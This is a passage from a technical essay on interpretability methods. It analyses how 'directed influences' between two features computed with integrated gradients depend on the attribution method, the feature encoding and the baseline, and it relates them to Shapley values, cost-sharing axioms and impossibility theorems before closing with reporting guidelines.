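Suppose a crop model receives rainfall and soil moisture as separate inputs. In the world, less rain makes soil drier, but when we mask the rainfall input, the moisture input keeps its value. Masking therefore blocks the effect we would need to observe to interpret the influence causally, and the influence of rainfall on moisture's score would be the same if moisture caused rain. Methods that use causal order, such as asymmetric Shapley values, require the user to supply it.

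A difference between the two directions in integrated gradients doesn't show how information flows through a model, because the method depends only on the function the model computes. For example, one program could compute x1·x2² by squaring x2 and then multiplying by x1, while another could multiply x1 by x2 and then by x2 again. Information from the two features meets at different points in these programs, but integrated gradients gives 4 and 8 for both. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restrict their analysis to attribution methods that depend only on the function. AttnLRP uses a network's internals, so this argument doesn't cover it, but its own rules for passing relevance backwards can also create a difference between directions. Tracing information through a network requires changing its internal values and observing the effects.

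The difference also doesn't show how the features depend on each other in the data. With the same model and baseline, the influences would still be 4 and 8 even if the two features were perfectly correlated in the dataset.

### The gap between two attribution methods

For two features, the difference between the directions has a simple equivalent. Let a be the amount feature 1 adds to the baseline prediction by itself. Its integrated gradients score is a plus the influence 2 → 1, and its Shapley value is a + I/2. Since the two influences under integrated gradients add up to I, subtracting one score from the other gives

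$$\phi_1^{\text{IG}} - \phi_1^{\text{Shapley}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\phi_{2\to 1} - \phi_{1\to 2}\bigr).$$

In the running example, this is 7 − 9 = (4 − 8)/2 = −2. For feature 2, the gap is the same size with the opposite sign, 8 − 6 = 2.

So feature 1 influences feature 2 more than the reverse exactly when integrated gradients gives feature 2 a higher score than the Shapley value does. Anyone with both sets of scores can find the difference between the directions without masking anything. If they also have the pure interaction, they can recover both influences, as 6 − 2 and 6 + 2.

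The identity holds for every path method because a and I are the same for all of them. It doesn't hold for gradient × input, which doesn't satisfy efficiency. With that method, feature 1's score exceeds its Shapley value by 15 − 9 = 6, while half the difference between the influences is (12 − 24)/2 = −6.

Larger interactions follow a similar rule. In a pure interaction of n features, a feature's integrated gradients score minus its Shapley value equals (n − 1)/n times the difference between the total influence it receives from the other features and the total it exerts on them. In the earlier product x1·x2²·x3 at (1, 1, 1), feature 2 receives ½ and exerts ¼, a difference of ¼. Its integrated gradients score is ½ and its Shapley value is ⅓, so the gap is ⅙, or two thirds of ¼. Because the factor depends on the size of the interaction, no single factor relates the totals in a model with interactions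 of several sizes.

A direction found with integrated gradients is therefore only as meaningful as that method's way of dividing an interaction. Someone who thinks the Shapley value divides the interaction correctly has no reason to accept the direction.

### Storing the same feature differently

Suppose we give the model z = x2² instead of x2. The function becomes x1 + x1·z and the input becomes (3, 4). Every prediction stays the same, but the interaction is now a product with equal exponents, so integrated gradients divides it equally between the two features. If we give it u = x2⁴ instead, the function becomes x1 + x1·√u at (3, 16), and the larger influence is in the opposite direction from the original.

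| Stored feature | Exponents in the interaction | 2 → 1 | 1 → 2 | Shapley, each way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x2 | 1 and 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| x2² | 1 and 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| x2⁴ | 1 and ½ | 8 | 4 | 6 |

Choices like this are common. The harvest from a circular field is the yield per square metre times the field's area, and a dataset might record either the area or the radius. If it records the area and the baseline is all zeros, yield and field size influence each other's scores equally, but if it records the radius, yield influences field size's score twice as much as the reverse. Gradient × input has the same problem. In the running example, its influences of 12 and 24 both become 12 when we store the square.

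This happens because re-encoding a feature is another way of choosing a path. A straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 4) in x1 and z is the curve x2 = 2√(x1/3) in x1 and x2, the same path that earlier left 6 points of the interaction on each side. By stretching and squeezing the two scales, we can turn the straight line into any rising curve, including one that stays close to the bottom or left edge of the rectangle. If the mixed partial derivative has the same sign throughout the rectangle, as it does here, some encodings make 2 → 1 larger and others make 1 → 2 larger.

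Some re-encodings don't change the result. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit has no effect if we convert the baseline too, because straight lines stay straight. Raising every feature to the same power also has no effect when the baseline is zero, because the path passes through the same points at a different speed. Image files usually store brightness on a scale close to a power of the light's intensity, so with a black baseline it hardly matters which of the two we use. The choice of encoding can matter for a table that mixes radius, income and age.

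### Starting from somewhere else

Changing the baseline has a larger effect because it changes both the interaction and how integrated gradients divides it. Suppose feature 2 starts at 1 instead of 0. The baseline prediction is 0, feature 1 alone raises it to 6, feature 2 alone leaves it at 0, and both together give 15, so the pure interaction is 9. The integrated gradients scores are 10 and 5, so the influences are 10 − 6 = 4 and 5 − 0 = 5.

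| Baseline | Pure interaction | 2 → 1 | 1 → 2 | Shapley, each way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 12 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| (0, 1) | 9 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| (0, 3) | −15 | −8 | −7 | −7.5 |

The influence 1 → 2 goes from being twice as large as 2 → 1 to being only a quarter larger. In the last row, feature 2's baseline is above its actual value. Both influences are then negative, and 2 → 1 is larger in absolute size.

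### Which changes should leave a score alone?

Economists studying how people should share a joint cost met this problem before machine-learning researchers did. Integrated gradients adapts a cost-sharing method called Aumann–Shapley, which *Three methods to share joint costs or surplus* (Friedman and Moulin, 1999) compares with the Shapley value and serial cost sharing. A standard requirement in cost sharing is that a person's share shouldn't depend on whether we measure their demand in litres or gallons. Sundararajan and Najmi applied a version of this requirement to feature attribution and called it affine scale invariance, which covers changes of unit and of zero point. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both meet it, so we can't use it to choose between them.

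Sprumont (1998), in *Ordinal Cost Sharing*, considers a much stricter requirement: the shares should stay the same under any change of scale that keeps larger demands larger. The Shapley value meets this too, since it uses only the predictions on masked inputs. In the running example, the requirement removes the asymmetry. Replacing x1 by x1/3 and x2 by x2²/4 makes both features run from 0 to 1. The interaction becomes 12 times their product, so swapping the two features changes nothing. A method that treats interchangeable features alike must then split the 12 points into 6 and 6. Under the requirement, re-encoding can't change the split, so the original split must also be 6 and 6.

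Sundararajan and Najmi also discuss demand monotonicity, the rule that if raising a feature never lowers the prediction, raising it shouldn't lower that feature's own score. Integrated gradients breaks this rule in the crop model min(x1, x2), where a tiny rise in the scarcer input can make it the more plentiful one and reduce its score to zero.

These results are a reason to use the Shapley value only if you want the invariance. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that one best method exists, because different sets of reasonable requirements each single out a different method. They recommend choosing a method based on the application.

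A defender of directed influences can also answer that the baseline and the encoding are part of the question. Baniecki and colleagues make this argument about masking. They write that their framework accepts any scheme for removing features, but that each scheme defines a different metagame and "answers a different interpretability question".

This is a good answer for baselines. A farmer might ask for a comparison with no fertiliser or with the usual dose, but these are different questions and shouldn't be expected to give the same number. The answer does require a meaningful baseline. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn accept that some models may have no input that represents the absence of features, and that methods of this kind may then be unsuitable.

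The defence is weaker for the choice of encoding. A farmer who records the radius of a field and one who records its area are asking the same question about the harvest. The encoding matters only to someone who cares about the inputs between the baseline and the actual values, such as an engineer who will widen the field a metre at a time and raise the yield by a fixed amount with each metre. Few people who want to know how two features interact have such a path in mind.

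### Two influences from an interaction of zero

The hardest case for either side is a model where the pure interaction vanishes and the influences don't. Consider

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2x_2 - x_1x_2^2$$

at (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros. The prediction is 0 with neither feature, with either one alone and with both, so the pure interaction is 0 and so are both Shapley values. Integrated gradients gives feature 1 two thirds of the first term and a third of the second, which is ⅔ − ⅓ = ⅓. Feature 2 gets ⅓ − ⅔ = −⅓. Neither feature has a score by itself, so the influences are +⅓ for 2 → 1 and −⅓ for 1 → 2.

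These numbers arguably come only from the path, since a path along the edges of the square gives 0 in both directions. On the straight line, x1 always equals x2 and the prediction stays at 0, so there is no change to explain. At each step, feature 1 raises the prediction and feature 2 lowers it by the same amount, and integrated gradients records the two effects separately.

But the model depends on both features. Halving x2 raises the prediction from 0 to ¼, and halving x1 lowers it to −¼. Someone who looked only at the four masked inputs would conclude that the model ignores its input. Integrated Hessians also gives the pair an entry of 0, with +⅓ and −⅓ in the individual entries, as if each feature acted alone. The directed influences at least assign the effect to the interaction between the two features.

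The rectangle helps to settle how much of this is structure. The mixed partial derivative is 2x1 − 2x2, which is positive below the diagonal and negative above it. For a rising path with height h(s) at x1 = s, the influence is

$$\phi_{2\to 1} = \int_0^1\bigl(2s\,h(s) - h(s)^2\bigr)\,ds = \frac{1}{3} - \int_0^1 \bigl(s-h(s)\bigr)^2\,ds.$$

The last integral is at most ⅓, and it reaches that value only when the path runs along the edges. So every other rising path gives a positive influence for 2 → 1 and a negative influence of the same size for 1 → 2. For example, storing x2² instead of x2 gives +0.3 and −0.3, respectively.

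No increasing re-encoding can reverse the signs in this model, whereas a fourth power was enough to reverse the direction in the running example. The opposite signs reflect how the model behaves, with the features reinforcing each other where x1 is ahead and working against each other where x2 is ahead. The magnitude, ⅓, still depends on the path. The signs also don't mean that feature 2 helps feature 1 while feature 1 harms feature 2, since masking either one leaves the prediction at 0.

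A second baseline can reveal the same structure without gradients. If feature 2 starts at ½, the pure interaction is −¼, and the influences are 0 for 2 → 1 and −¼ for 1 → 2. If feature 1 starts at ½ and feature 2 at 0, the pure interaction is +¼, and the influences are ¼ for 2 → 1 and 0 for 1 → 2. This check is harder with tokens, which is one reason to be cautious about the opposite signs in the addition network.

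### What scores can establish about a model

Some doubts about attribution scores in general also apply to directed influences. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked what one can infer from a feature's score about how the model responds to a small change in that feature. Their theorem covers methods that are both efficient and linear, including integrated gradients and Shapley values. Linear here means that in a model without interactions, each feature gets the score it would get in a model of its own.

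A single feature is enough to show the idea behind the proof. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. Efficiency then fixes the score at f(1) − f(0), whatever the model does in between. If f rises between 0.9 and 1.1, we can still give f(0), and therefore the score, any value by changing f only between 0 and 0.9. The same is true if f falls or stays constant near 1, so a score of 5 is compatible with all three.

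Bilodeau and colleagues show that such models exist for any input and any feature, as long as the class of models can represent simple functions made of linear pieces and the baseline extends outside that neighbourhood. So no test based on the score alone is guaranteed to do better than guessing. For example, a test guaranteed to recognise 80% of rising models can't be guaranteed to recognise more than 20% of falling ones.

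This is a worst case over all models in the class, and trained networks might behave better. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They used each score to guess whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tables, but on images every method was near chance. For integrated gradients, a baseline of zeros generally did worse than a baseline of each feature's minimum value. Bilodeau and colleagues see no way to know the right baseline in advance without strong knowledge of the model and data.

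Reporting both directions doesn't avoid the problem. Compare the models

$$x_1x_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bigl(-x_1 + 6x_1^2 - 4x_1^3\bigr)\,x_2$$

at (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros. Both predict 1 with both features present and 0 on every other masked input. For any model of the form g(x1)·x2 with g(0) = 0, the influence 1 → 2 under integrated gradients is the average of g between 0 and 1, and 2 → 1 is the rest of g(1). Both models have an average of ½ and a final value of 1, so all four influences are ½. Yet a slight increase in x1 raises the first prediction and lowers the second at the same rate.

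The theorem does not affect the masking interpretation, because it concerns small changes near the input, whereas an influence measures the effect of removing a feature completely. It does rule out advice such as "change feature 1 a little, since feature 2 depends on it so strongly". To answer such questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on the changed inputs, which is reliable but can take many runs. In their example, it takes about 20,000 runs to find out whether a model responds to a small change in ten watermark pixels, with a detection rate above 90% and no false alarms. That many runs are needed even if we know a limit on how steeply the model's output can change.

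In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced the prediction. They prove that raw gradients aren't informative about differentiable functions in general, and that Shapley explanations aren't informative about decision trees in general. Both become informative when the model is simple enough, for instance when the trees are shallow. An explanation can also become informative if a developer supplies evidence that it holds throughout a region around the input. Günther and colleagues don't analyse integrated gradients separately, but supplying such evidence makes sense for directed influences too, since a tiny change in the input can sometimes reverse them.

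*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a theorem that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The argument relies on the Rashomon property, roughly that equally good models can rank the same features differently. A difference between two directions also depends on the model, so a finding about one trained network may not hold for another that predicts equally well.

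Baniecki and colleagues acknowledge the scepticism of Bilodeau and colleagues, but respond that attribution methods remain crucial for analysing large vision models. This claim about usefulness is compatible with the theorem, because a method can help people find the right patches of an image without showing how the output would change if a pixel were slightly brighter.

### Reporting a directed influence

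Readers can judge a directed influence only if they know what went into it. A report could follow these steps:

1. Name the attribution method, the baseline value of every feature and the scale on which each feature enters the model. Writing "radius in metres" is better than "field size".
2. Give both directions with their signs. A single arrow for the larger one hides whether the other is slightly smaller, zero or negative.
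3. Give the sum of the two directions next to the pure interaction. With two features and a path method, they should match, so a gap indicates numerical error. Under gradient × input, a gap is normal. With more features, say which other features were present or how the influences average over them.
4. Repeat the calculation with a second baseline that would also make sense to the user. If the larger influence changes direction, report both results and make no general claim about direction.
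5. If a feature has another natural scale, such as area instead of radius, repeat the calculation with that as well.

For the running example, an author using integrated gradients could say that the two features reinforce each other with a baseline of either (0, 0) or (0, 1). The author could also say that feature 2's score depends more on feature 1 than feature 1's score does on feature 2, but only if the model receives x2 rather than its square.
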